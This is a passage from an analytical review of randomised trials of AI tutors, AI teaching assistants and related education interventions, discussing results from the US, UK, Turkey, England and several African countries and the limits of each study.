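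Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, and the second trial is good evidence that inexpensive advice helps. But the contrast between the trials is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The first set of emails changed so few students' behaviour that even a useful tool would have raised the class average only slightly. The midterm estimate is also so imprecise that the true gain could have been as large as the one on the final. The second set of emails may have improved students' study habits in general, including their use of other chatbots.

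A 2026 trial by Chung and colleagues in a high-school Python course varied how practice problems were chosen. Both groups had the same GPT-4o tutor, but it tailored the order and difficulty of the problems to each student in one group and followed a fixed sequence in the other. Students with the tailored problems scored 0.15 SD higher on the unaided test. Better explanations can't account for the difference, since both groups had the same tutor. A student who struggles with loops gets more from another easy loop problem than from a hard problem on the next topic, however well the tutor explains it.

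### One lesson in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran the largest of these trials in March 2026, with more than 6,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They all spent one class period on a maths platform called NUMI, which offered videos, practice questions and feedback. When pupils made a mistake, those without AI saw a worked solution, while those with AI got a tutor that took them through the problem step by step and avoided giving the answer. The trial therefore compared the AI tutor with decent software, which is a harder standard than a textbook or nothing.

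The researchers also randomly assigned half the pupils to a "mastery" rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The other half could move on when they liked. The mastery rule gives pupils a reason to pay attention to the tutor, because they must get the next question right as well.

A week later, pupils answered four questions in class without help. Among those under the mastery rule, 40.2% of the AI group and 37.0% of the others got the main practised question right, a marginally significant difference of about 0.06 SD (p = 0.065). The two groups did equally well on the matching question from a topic they had not practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice. AI made no difference among pupils who were free to move on.

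The gain is small, but it is about as large as the benefit of practising that exercise at all. It may have come from how pupils recovered from mistakes. In the lesson records, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to return to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer to do so and completed fewer questions in the lesson.

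Without AI, the mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row by 29 percentage points, but it did not improve their scores a week later. Platforms report this sort of progress to schools, but here it was a poor guide to what pupils remembered. The delayed test was too short for a useful comparison of strong and weak pupils.

### A semester at the University of Maryland

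The University of Maryland wanted evidence before offering its own AI study assistant to all 40,000 students. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using materials each instructor selected. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial in autumn 2025 in which researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from English to biology.

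*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the AI tutor. Across all courses the loss was 0.29 SD, which is only marginally significant. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

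However, only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and some 40% of those had a single session. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) argues that such large effects are implausible with so little use. The arithmetic supports this. If the assistant harmed only the students who opened it, it would have had to lower their grades by almost 2.5 SD to pull the class average down by 0.37 SD. That harm, in many cases from one conversation, would be larger than the benefit Bloom famously reported from tutoring.

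The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* page also reports that the losses appeared even among students who had access and never used it, so something other than using the software must have lowered their grades. Instructors may have taught differently once they had an assistant to rely on, or the two groups of instructors may have differed from the start. Comparing sections of the same course reduces that risk, but with 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders can shift the average. The measure of participation has the same weakness, because students take fewer online quizzes if their instructor sets fewer.

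Course grades are also a poor substitute for a common unaided test. The trial provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant answered directly by default and only two instructors had the tutor mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

Jennifer King Rice, the provost who commissioned the trial, is also one of its authors. "We don't have clear findings from the study," Rice told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. Her reading is sensible, because the trial gives the university no reason to expect better grades from switching the assistant on but is only weak evidence that the assistant does harm. The university has put the wider release on hold.

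Smaller course-length studies have mostly found neither gains nor losses in learning. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found that a similar tutor had no significant effect on performance in an introductory marketing course. For *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield (2025) allowed AI in one section of a University of Massachusetts course and banned it in another, but did not randomise individual students. According to a summary, *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, students in the section with AI were more confident and participated more in class, but did no better on proctored exams.

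### Do guardrails decide the result?

In the Turkish trial, guardrails on the chatbot prevented a loss in learning but did not produce a gain. This is strong evidence, because Bastani and colleagues randomised the guardrails and kept the model and the lessons the same. The trial is still the main support for the popular reading of this research, that plain chatbots harm learning and tutors with guardrails improve it.

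The other trials fit the popular reading less well.

| Trial and group | Task during study | Could the AI give answers? | Effect on unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Maths problems | Yes | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, guardrails | Maths problems | No | About zero |
| Kestin and colleagues | Physics problems | One step at a time | +0.73 to +1.3 SD |
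| Fischer and colleagues, tutor throughout | Reading a textbook | Yes | +0.34 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues, tutor after ten minutes | Reading a textbook | Yes, after the wait | +0.13 SD, not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | Reading and an essay | Yes | +0.27 SD |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, free to move on | Maths problems | No | About zero |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, mastery rule | Maths problems | No | About +0.06 SD, marginal |

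Students in Berlin and Vermont who could ask the AI anything learned more than students without it. In Tennessee, an AI with guardrails alone did not improve learning beyond ordinary practice software. The Berlin trial tested a delay, and the tutor answered equally freely in both groups, so citing the trial as evidence against guardrails, as some do, goes too far.

Differences between the tasks may better explain the results. In Turkey, the exam tested the kind of problem students had been practising, so each answer from the chatbot replaced practice they needed. In Berlin, students had nothing to hand in and had to understand the chapter to earn the money, so answers about the chapter helped them. The Vermont students could have AI write their essay, but the test covered facts about the topic, and students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

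On this account, a chatbot harms learning when it takes over the activity that students are later tested on. The account also fits a study by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Contractor and Reyes, in which software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test taken without the assistant.

The explanation is tentative because it was devised to fit results that were already known, and because the trials also differ in the students' age, the subject, the length of the sessions and whether students were paid for correct answers. A proper test would give the same students maths problems and a chapter to read, with and without guardrails on the AI help for each. If the guardrails helped as much with the chapter as with the problems, the explanation would be wrong.

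Even without that trial, schools can conclude that guardrails make most sense for exercises set purely as practice, such as expanding the bracket in 3(x − 2), and matter less when a student is trying to understand a text. In either case, guardrails need to be combined with other measures. In Tennessee, the gain appeared only with a rule that made pupils use the help, and in Chile, three emails of advice had an effect where access alone had shown none.

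### The retracted average

Wang and Fan's meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT, published in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025, was widely cited before the journal retracted it over discrepancies in the analysis. It had reported an average effect on learning performance of 0.867 SD, which would take a student from the middle of the ranking to about the 81st percentile.

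Even a correct calculation would not have produced a meaningful average, because the studies measured different things. Some tested students while they could still use ChatGPT. In the Turkish trial, practice scores with the plain chatbot would count as a large benefit, while the same students' exam scores would count as a loss. Averaging the two would measure neither how much help students got nor how much they learned.

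The studies also differed in what they compared ChatGPT with, which might be an ordinary lesson, a worksheet or nothing. If the ChatGPT group also has more time, new materials and an enthusiastic teacher, the measured effect of ChatGPT includes the effects of those too. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues made this criticism in *ChatGPT in education: An effect in search of a cause* (2025), using a different meta-analysis as their example. They argued that an effect means little unless a study describes what students did with ChatGPT and what the comparison group did instead, and uses a valid measure of learning.

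Small studies can also inflate the pooled estimate. With 20 students in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 SD to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects of such studies will average more than 0.64 SD even when the true effect is 0.1 SD. Pooling more of these studies makes the estimate look more precise without correcting the bias.

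Contractor and Reyes pooled only randomised experiments. Their own estimates and 22 others, from 13 experiments, average 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. This is about a fifth of the retracted figure and more believable, but it combines results from plain chatbots, purpose-built tutors and teacher-led sessions in Nigeria, so it doesn't show a school how much any one of them would help.

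### What short trials with an assigned tool leave out

In most of these trials, students had little reason to rush. Those in the Berlin laboratory could not leave early, and those at Middlebury spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI. At home, a student who finishes the essay in ten minutes can spend the other 23 on something else. In terms of the exam formula from the previous section, a laboratory trial measures the gain per hour while holding the number of hours fixed. Contractor and Reyes make the same point, and do not conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

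Students outside a trial also choose which tool they use. The researchers in Berlin blocked every other website, yet had to exclude two students who kept the tutor or the textbook open during the test. Students whose school provides a tutor with guardrails can still use any chatbot on their phones, so the effect of an assigned tutor is closer to an upper limit on what guardrails can prevent. Evidence on free use has to come from studies like the one by Strömberg and colleagues, which followed pupils in Chinese secondary schools.

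Supervised sessions don't show how hard it can be to get students to use a tool at all, which was a severe problem in the US reading trials reported in *Access is Not Enough*. Barshay reports a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as its makers intend. Goblins, an AI maths tutor in Arizona, did better on a modest target, with half of 6,000 pupils solving at least two problems a week. Those pupils scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But the pupils were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, and keen pupils may have practised more and learned more anyway.

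The delays before testing are also short. The Vermont and Tennessee trials waited a week, and those at Harvard and in Berlin tested students straight after the lesson. Tests this early would miss both the later losses that Wei and Zhou's model predicts and any benefit that builds up slowly, such as a student keeping up with algebra because they had help in the first month.

A trial that randomises students within a school leaves the school's teaching, timetable and exam weighting unchanged. If AI tutors led a district to hire fewer teachers or stop setting homework, both groups would be affected, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. Researchers can only detect such effects by comparing whole schools or districts over years.

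## Randomised trials that change the part played by tutors and teachers

Most of the trials in the previous section compared an AI tutor with no AI. A school can't use them to predict what would happen if it kept the software but removed the human tutor or teacher, because that depends on what that person contributed. A few researchers have instead varied what tutors and teachers do, or what students believe about them.

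An AI tutor can explain a subject, but a person can contribute at least three other things: supervision, which here means checking and correcting the AI's messages; motivation, which means getting a student to start work and keep at it; and a lasting relationship, in which a student and the same adult get to know each other over months.

| What a person supplies | Example with 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 | Comparison that would isolate it |
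|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A tutor deletes a misleading hint about the bracket | An AI tutor alone, against the same AI with a tutor who checks its messages |
| Motivation | An adult gets the student to open the laptop and try again after a wrong answer | An AI tutor alone, against the same AI with an adult who encourages but doesn't teach |
| A lasting relationship | A tutor remembers the mistake from last month, and the student wants to show that it's fixed | The same adult all year, against a different adult each week, with the same AI |

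### An adult beside the pupil

The two US reading trials in *Access is Not Enough* come closest to isolating motivation. In one district, 174 pupils in grades 1 to 5 used an AI reading platform in after-school programmes, with programme staff as tutors. In the other, 181 pupils in grades 1 to 3 used it during the school day, with middle-school students who did well in English as tutors. Most of the pupils came from poor families.

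The researchers randomly assigned pupils to work alone or in a group of two to five with a tutor. The tutors asked pupils how they were, fixed technical problems and encouraged them, but didn't teach reading. Pupils in groups therefore had about 15 minutes of each half-hour session for the platform, while pupils working alone had the full 30.

Having a tutor still raised weekly use of the platform, by one minute in the after-school district, where pupils working alone averaged 2.2 minutes, and by 4.4 minutes in the other district, where they averaged 5.2. The number of stories pupils read rose by 71% and 80%, respectively. These percentages are large because pupils working alone read so little. In the after-school district, they read 0.28 stories a week, compared with 0.48 for pupils with a tutor. The company that makes the platform says pupils typically need at least 30 minutes a week to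 benefit.

Reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising given how little extra practice pupils did. They read for about 22 minutes more over the whole after-school programme and 98 minutes more in the other district. With two sessions planned a week for about 22 weeks, the after-school tutors added roughly half a minute of reading per planned session. The trials provide little evidence about whether motivation helps pupils learn, because they barely changed how much pupils practised.

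The tutors also had no detectable effect on whether a pupil ever opened the platform. A large minority of pupils working alone never opened it, and these pupils tended to have lower scores and were more likely to receive special education. The problem may have been partly organisational, since tutors couldn't encourage pupils whose sessions never took place. The effect of having a tutor varied a lot from site to site, which fits this explanation.

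Nobody checked the AI's messages in either group, so such checks can't explain the extra use. But the tutors' encouragement came with a small group, a fixed routine and technical help, and some pupils may have grown attached to their tutor over the months. To separate these influences, researchers would need another group in which an adult only keeps the laptops working.

### A tutor who checks every message

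*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. In May and June 2025, the pupils worked through short maths units on Eedi's platform. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a text chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to an expert human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. In the LearnLM chats, a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote each of the model's messages before the pupil saw it.

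| Result after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | AI with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on at least one follow-up attempt | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most, because pupils answered that question without help. The supervised AI's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a deficit of 1.4 points to a lead of 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the supervised AI was better. That is encouraging for a trial of this size, but it is based on one multiple-choice question per unit, which a pupil who guessed would get right a quarter of the time.

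Tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's 3,617 messages after changing at most a character or two, usually an emoji. When they later reviewed all their edits, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. No pupil used the AI without a tutor, so the trial can't support the conclusion in the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* that AI "can function as a reliable instructional tool on its own".

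Tutors substantively changed almost a quarter of the AI's messages, and each change also affected what the pupil wrote next. If tutors had made these edits at random, a chat with ten AI messages would have had only a 7% chance of containing none. The edits were probably concentrated in difficult chats, so the true share of chats with no edits is likely to be higher. But pupils in difficult chats would also suffer most if nobody checked the messages.

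The tutors mostly edited for reasons unrelated to maths. About 44% of edits changed the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or run out of patience. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 20% changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet a pupil she had helped before, which the AI couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

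So the tutors were providing motivation as well as supervision, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. It does isolate the benefit of giving an expert tutor AI drafts to work from. The tutors saw speed as the main advantage, and 82% chose the ability to support several pupils at once as the most useful feature.

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026. According to Eedi's announcement, *Launched*, it covers 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools over 12 weeks. One group gets practice questions and recorded videos, and a second gets human tutors. A third gets an AI tutor that is given the question and the pupil's likely misunderstanding, and a fourth gets the same AI tutor with extra information about the pupil. Each pupil stays in one group throughout and takes a standardised maths test at the end, which makes this a much better test of learning than the 2025 trial.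 But human tutors again review every AI message, so this trial won't show what the AI can do alone either. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 and appears not to have published any by early December.

The comparison between the two AI groups tests whether pupils benefit when the software has extra information about them, which bears on the value of a tutor's relationship with a pupil. The registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), says that this information includes the pupil's past results and earlier misunderstandings. With the 1,200 pupils originally planned, the trial would have had only a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between these groups, so a null result wouldn't show that the information makes no difference.

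Another Eedi trial, *Bridging the Gap*, runs from September 2026 to June 2027 with middle-school pupils from low-income families. The AI starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. This is closer to how a school might use such a system, but pupils get both kinds of help, so the trial can't measure how much each contributes.

### AI in place of the tutor

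Other researchers have compared an AI working alone with a human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an admission test for US graduate schools, after AI tutoring, expert human tutoring or no tutoring. The gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent, meaning any difference was probably smaller than a margin the researchers had set. One AI tutor cost about half a US cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for the human tutors.

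On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment reported in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

Both studies replace everything the person does at once. If the AI does worse, the reason could be that nobody corrected it, that nobody encouraged the student or that it explained less well. If it does as well, the students may not have needed much encouragement. People who take part in a study of GRE questions probably need less encouragement than a seven-year-old in an after-school club, which may be why AI alone can match an expert in the first setting and go unopened in the second.

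### AI advice for the tutor

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) kept a human tutor in every session and gave half the tutors an AI adviser. From March to May 2024, 783 tutors taught about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 6 by text chat in a southern US school district. All the pupils had scored below the expected level for their grade.

When a pupil made a mistake, tutors with the adviser could press a button to get three possible replies, which they could edit, replace or ignore. The researchers had based the adviser on how experienced teachers reasoned aloud about pupils' mistakes.

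At the end of a session, pupils took a short quiz they had to pass before moving on to the next topic. The adviser raised the pass rate from 62% to 66%. Tutors often didn't press the button, so the estimated effect of using it was larger, at 14 percentage points. The ratio of the two effects implies that tutors used it in roughly three sessions out of ten.

The pass rate rose most among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, from 56% to 65%. This at least matched the rate for pupils of highly rated tutors without the adviser. The gain may be due to changes in teaching seen in the chat records. Tutors at this company often answered a mistake with a stock phrase such as "Please try again", or gave away the answer. Those with the adviser asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often, and gave less generic praise.

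If a pupil solves 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and gets 7, a weak tutor might just say that the answer is incorrect, while the adviser would suggest asking what the 3 multiplies. A strong tutor would have asked that anyway. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised access to the adviser, not the replies, so they can't be sure that better questions caused the gain.

The benefit did not show up in the year-end maths test. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year with the adviser might add 0.024 SD, which is small even compared with the 0.06 to 0.09 SD that tutoring achieved in large US districts. But the adviser costs only about $20 per tutor per year.

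Pupils also rated, on a five-point scale, how much their tutor cared about how well they did in maths. The average was about 4.3 whether or not the tutor had the AI adviser. Wang and colleagues had expected higher ratings with the adviser, but the result is mildly reassuring, because tutors who had it did not seem colder to their pupils. The ratings cover fewer than half of the sessions, and most pupils met any one tutor too rarely to form much of an opinion.

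The trial provides no evidence for removing human tutors, because every pupil had one. It measures what AI adds to a tutor's skill while the tutor still provides whatever motivation they did before.

### AI assistants for classroom teachers

Teachers can also use AI before the lesson, without pupils seeing it. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested this in a Turkish private school chain in spring 2025 (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, 2026). They gave a random group of teachers a GPT-4o-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, then followed 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 schools for ten weeks.

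Pupils whose teachers had the assistant were 0.11 standard deviations less motivated, roughly the difference between the 50th and 46th percentiles. They found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. The drop was larger where teachers had already used AI heavily. Average exam scores didn't change.

*Efficient ≠ Good*, by the education researcher Paul Kirschner, reports that exam scores fell by 0.129 SD among pupils of weaker teachers, and that those pupils' confidence fell by 0.183 SD. External examiners set the exams, so stricter marking by the teachers can't explain the lower scores. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm, but many pupils scored close to the maximum, which leaves less room for a difference to appear among the strongest classes. The researchers identified weaker teachers by their pupils' earlier marks, and low marks may reflect the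 pupils as much as the teaching.

In about two thirds of their conversations with the assistant, teachers asked for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The typical conversation had only two prompts, which suggests that teachers rarely asked for improvements. Sungu told Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, that stronger teachers may treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones may use it as it is. Pupils may also miss out on a teacher's own examples and style. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials.

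Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared one assistant with teachers' usual practice. If many of them were already using ChatGPT, the effect of AI-written lessons could be larger than the trial's estimate.

The pupils had the same teachers for the same number of lessons in both groups, so a survey of contact hours would have found no change, yet the pupils became less motivated. The trial is therefore useful evidence about motivation, although it doesn't isolate it. Pupils may be motivated partly by the thought their teacher puts into a lesson.

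In the US trial, weaker tutors benefited most from AI, while in Turkey it was the pupils of weaker teachers who did worse. The timing of the help may explain the difference. An adviser that suggests a question just after a pupil makes a mistake gives a weak tutor a better way to respond. An assistant that writes the whole worksheet lets a weak teacher skip the preparation, including working out where pupils will go wrong. The trials also used different tests, a quiz straight after the session in one and an external exam in the other, which may explain part of the contrast.

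### Lesson planning in England

Aila is a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, which provides curriculum materials to English schools. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila drafts a plan that the teacher can refine. In autumn 2025, 464 teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11 took part in a ten-week trial of Aila. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds school research, published the results in October 2026 as *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*.

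Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the others. Independent teachers judged their materials to be no worse. In an earlier trial by the same charity, ChatGPT cut preparation time by 31%, but the comparison group was asked not to use AI at all, whereas teachers in the Aila trial could use any other AI tool.

The saving is surprisingly large for so little use. Teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons, according to the charity's longer summary, *Does using Aila … reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?* For a teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two, so Aila would have to save nearly half an hour on each. This is possible when a teacher plans an unfamiliar lesson from scratch, which is what Aila is for. But teachers recorded their own time in diaries and knew which group they were in, so they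 may have somewhat overstated the saving.

New teachers and those unsure of their subject benefited most. The English trial didn't measure pupils' learning, which would be valuable to know because in Turkey it was the weaker teachers' pupils who lost ground. Many of the English teachers adapted Aila's drafts before using them, and harm from 7% of lessons would be hard to detect even if the trial had measured learning.

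A teacher who edits carefully may also save less time. Sungu uses AI to make games and polls for his university classes, and says that fixing the output takes as much time as the AI saves him. "It's not a time saver," he says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. If he is typical, schools can't count on both the full time saving and careful preparation.

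Neither planning trial in England shows how teachers used the time they saved. A teacher with 49 free minutes might spend them with a struggling pupil, on marking or at home. There is therefore evidence that AI saves teachers time, but not that this increases their contact with pupils.

### The same tutor under two labels

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) tested whether students value a tutor for being human by changing only what they believed about who was helping them. Each of the 27 computer science students had two text-chat sessions of about half an hour, one with a "human tutor" and one with an "AI tutor". Both tutors were the same human researcher.

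Students rated the two about equally for making them feel competent, and 13 of them remarked on how similar the feedback was. Their median rating for connection to the tutor was 19 out of 24 with the human label and 16 with the AI label. This difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.038), but not after correcting for tests on four scales. In interviews, 11 students doubted that an AI could really care about them or connect with them. One preferred knowing that a person "has got my back".

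The human label made some students work harder, but others worried about making mistakes or asking too many questions. Those students may find it easier to ask an AI tutor for help.

The tutor knew which role they were playing with the first ten students, and could have been warmer in one role than in another. Vu and colleagues then hid the role labels from the tutor and found no clear change in the tutor's messages. They didn't test how much students learned.

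Earlier experiments on feedback labels, which Vu and colleagues review, found that the labels affected people's feelings more than their performance. In 2009, Lipnevich and Smith gave students detailed comments on their essays and attributed the comments to either an instructor or a computer. The label made little difference to students' performance, but in a follow-up, some dismissed the computer's praise because they assumed it praised everybody. More recent studies have found that people rate the same message as less supportive when they think an AI wrote it. Results on trust are mixed, and some students trust an AI's feedback more than a person's.

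Er and colleagues gave students in a Java programming course feedback from either an instructor or GPT-4. Students with the instructor's feedback found it more useful and improved their work more. They didn't know who had written it, so the instructor's advantage came from the comments themselves. A better model could remove that advantage, but it wouldn't necessarily make students believe that the AI cares.

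### What a lasting relationship adds

A half-hour chat can test the effect of a student believing that a person is present, but not the effect of a relationship with a tutor. The Eedi trials don't test the effect of a relationship either. In the first, the platform randomly chose the kind of tutor again for each chat, and in the second, tutors move between groups from day to day. Wang and colleagues had expected pupils to meet the same tutor often, but the company's matching system kept giving them new ones.

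High-impact tutoring keeps each pupil with the same tutor, but trials usually compare it with no tutoring, so they measure the combined effect of the relationship and many extra hours of teaching. *Access is Not Enough* cites research linking good relationships with teachers to greater motivation and persistence. This link is also hard to interpret, since motivated pupils may be easier to get on with. Fesler and colleagues reviewed the causal research on AI in schools and found that it had largely ignored pupils' social and emotional development.

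A direct test would give every pupil the same AI tutor and a weekly meeting with an adult for a year. Half the pupils would see the same adult each week, and the other half would see a different adult each week, with the same training and notes. If both groups worked equally hard and learned the same amount, schools could rotate staff without reducing learning, though pupils might still have good reasons to want someone who knows them.

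## Field trials where teachers are scarce

Even a mediocre AI tutor could help in a school without a maths teacher, where the alternative may be no maths lessons. But a government short of money could also buy the tutor and stop trying to hire a teacher.

### How many teachers are missing

UNESCO's *Global Report on Teachers* (2024) estimates that schools need to recruit 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030 for every child to complete secondary school. Of these, 42% (18.5 million) would fill new posts, and the rest would replace teachers who retire or leave.

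| Region (millions of teachers) | Working in 2022 | Replacements needed | New posts needed | Total to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 8.5 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 15.0 |
| Southern Asia | 15.0 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Europe and Northern America | 12.6 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| South-Eastern Asia | 6.8 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| World | 73.1 | 25.4 | 18.5 | 44.0 |

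To have enough teachers, Sub-Saharan Africa would have to more than double its teaching workforce. The number of secondary teachers would have to more than triple, from 3.5 million to about 11 million. On current trends, only 4 of 44 countries in the region will have enough secondary teachers by 2030.

The estimate is the number of teachers that countries must recruit by 2030 to reach full enrolment with at most 40 pupils per teacher in primary schools and 25 in secondary schools. It is not a count of advertised vacancies. In 2016 UNESCO projected 69 million, and writers on AI tutors still cite that figure. The estimate has fallen since then partly because countries have hired many teachers, but also because fewer years remain before 2030 in which teachers can leave and need replacing.

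The main problem in Europe and North America is keeping teachers, while in sub-Saharan Africa it is paying for them as the number of children grows. UNESCO estimates that the additional teaching posts needed worldwide would cost about $120 billion a year. Many working teachers also lack training. Low-income countries have 52 primary pupils for each trained teacher, compared with 15 in high-income countries.

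### What older software needed

Governments have tried to make up for weak teaching with technology before. Peru spent about $180 million on laptops for students, and a decade later an evaluation found that students with laptops were doing slightly worse than those without. The example comes from *AI for social good*, an overview by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

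Software that adjusts the difficulty to each pupil has a better record. Muralidharan and colleagues (2019) tested an after-school programme in India that raised middle-school pupils' scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. But pupils spent half of each 90-minute session in a small group with a teaching assistant, so the gain combines the effects of the software, the assistant and many extra hours of study.

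Trials in China found gains in maths and Mandarin too, though the rural programmes depended on the close monitoring that Strömberg and colleagues describe.

### After school in Nigeria

The best-known trial of generative AI in a poor country took place in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of eligible students, most of them about 15, signed up for an after-school English programme. A lottery gave 657 of them a place, and the other 671 had only their normal lessons.

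The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pairs of students shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, a free general chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, to work on topics from their English course. A teacher supplied an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor. The teacher then walked around the room to keep the pairs on task, but did not teach. The teachers had three days of training.

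On a paper test at the end, the students with a place scored 0.31 SD higher. This widely quoted figure includes questions about AI and digital skills, where students who had just spent six weeks using a chatbot had an obvious advantage. The gain was 0.24 SD in English alone, and 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work and wasn't designed for the trial. These are large gains for students who attended about 13 hours on average.

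De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. The conversion assumes an ordinary school year in Nigeria adds only about 0.16 SD, so the number of years partly reflects how little students normally learn. They also project that a full year of the programme would add 1.2 to 2.2 SD, which assumes that later sessions would help as much as earlier ones. The upper figure would exceed what Bloom claimed for one-to-one human tutoring.

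The main weakness is missing data. About 36% of the students with a place and 50% of those without one did not take the final test. If the programme encouraged strong students to turn up for the test, it would look more effective than it was. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect stays positive under a worst-case correction, which drops the top scorers from the programme group until both groups have the same share of missing students. That is surprising, because the correction would drop about 22% of the programme group's scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this would lower the group's average by nearly 0.4 SD, which is more than the whole effect. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every exhibit in the paper, but this can't recover the missing scores.

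The worst case is unlikely. Frequent power and internet failures probably made the effect look smaller, as did some teachers letting students from the comparison group into the sessions. But the result depends heavily on the largest school, which supplied a third of the students. Without it, the effect falls by half to 0.16 SD.

The pilot cost about $48 per student. Adding one more student would have cost about $9, and a year-long programme would cost an estimated $124 per student.

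### Study halls in Ghana

In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. Pupils in grades 3 to 8 at Rising Academies schools used it in two half-hour study-hall sessions a week for eight months. Vota (2026) reports in *Ambitious AI in Education Can Beat $11 Per Child Phone Tutoring* that their maths scores rose by 0.36 SD.

The pupils worked through the maths on their own, but timetabled sessions ensured that they started, which many pupils in the US reading trials did not. As in India, extra practice may explain part of the gain, because pupils used Rori outside their maths lessons. A phone also needs less power than a computer lab, so Rori could reach schools that the Nigerian programme could not.

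### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, describes a trial in Sierra Leone that came closer to separating the effect of AI from that of added study time. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8, in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools. From October to December 2025, half of the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The other half had four ordinary lessons, so both groups had the same amount of timetabled maths.

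Gemini ran in a mode with guardrails, and only 2% of its messages gave a direct solution. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers in both groups had received the same one-day training.

Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49, on a test written by an outside company. The Gemini classes had started slightly behind, and without adjusting for this, the estimate is 0.22 SD, which could be due to chance.

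Extra lessons are unlikely to explain the gain. If anything, they favoured the comparison group, for whom one teacher organised additional classes. But the Gemini classes also got pair work, a new lesson structure and devices. A monitor stationed at each school throughout charged the tablets and dealt with technical problems. A ministry that handed out tablets without the monitors could not expect the same result.

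### Who gained and who was left out

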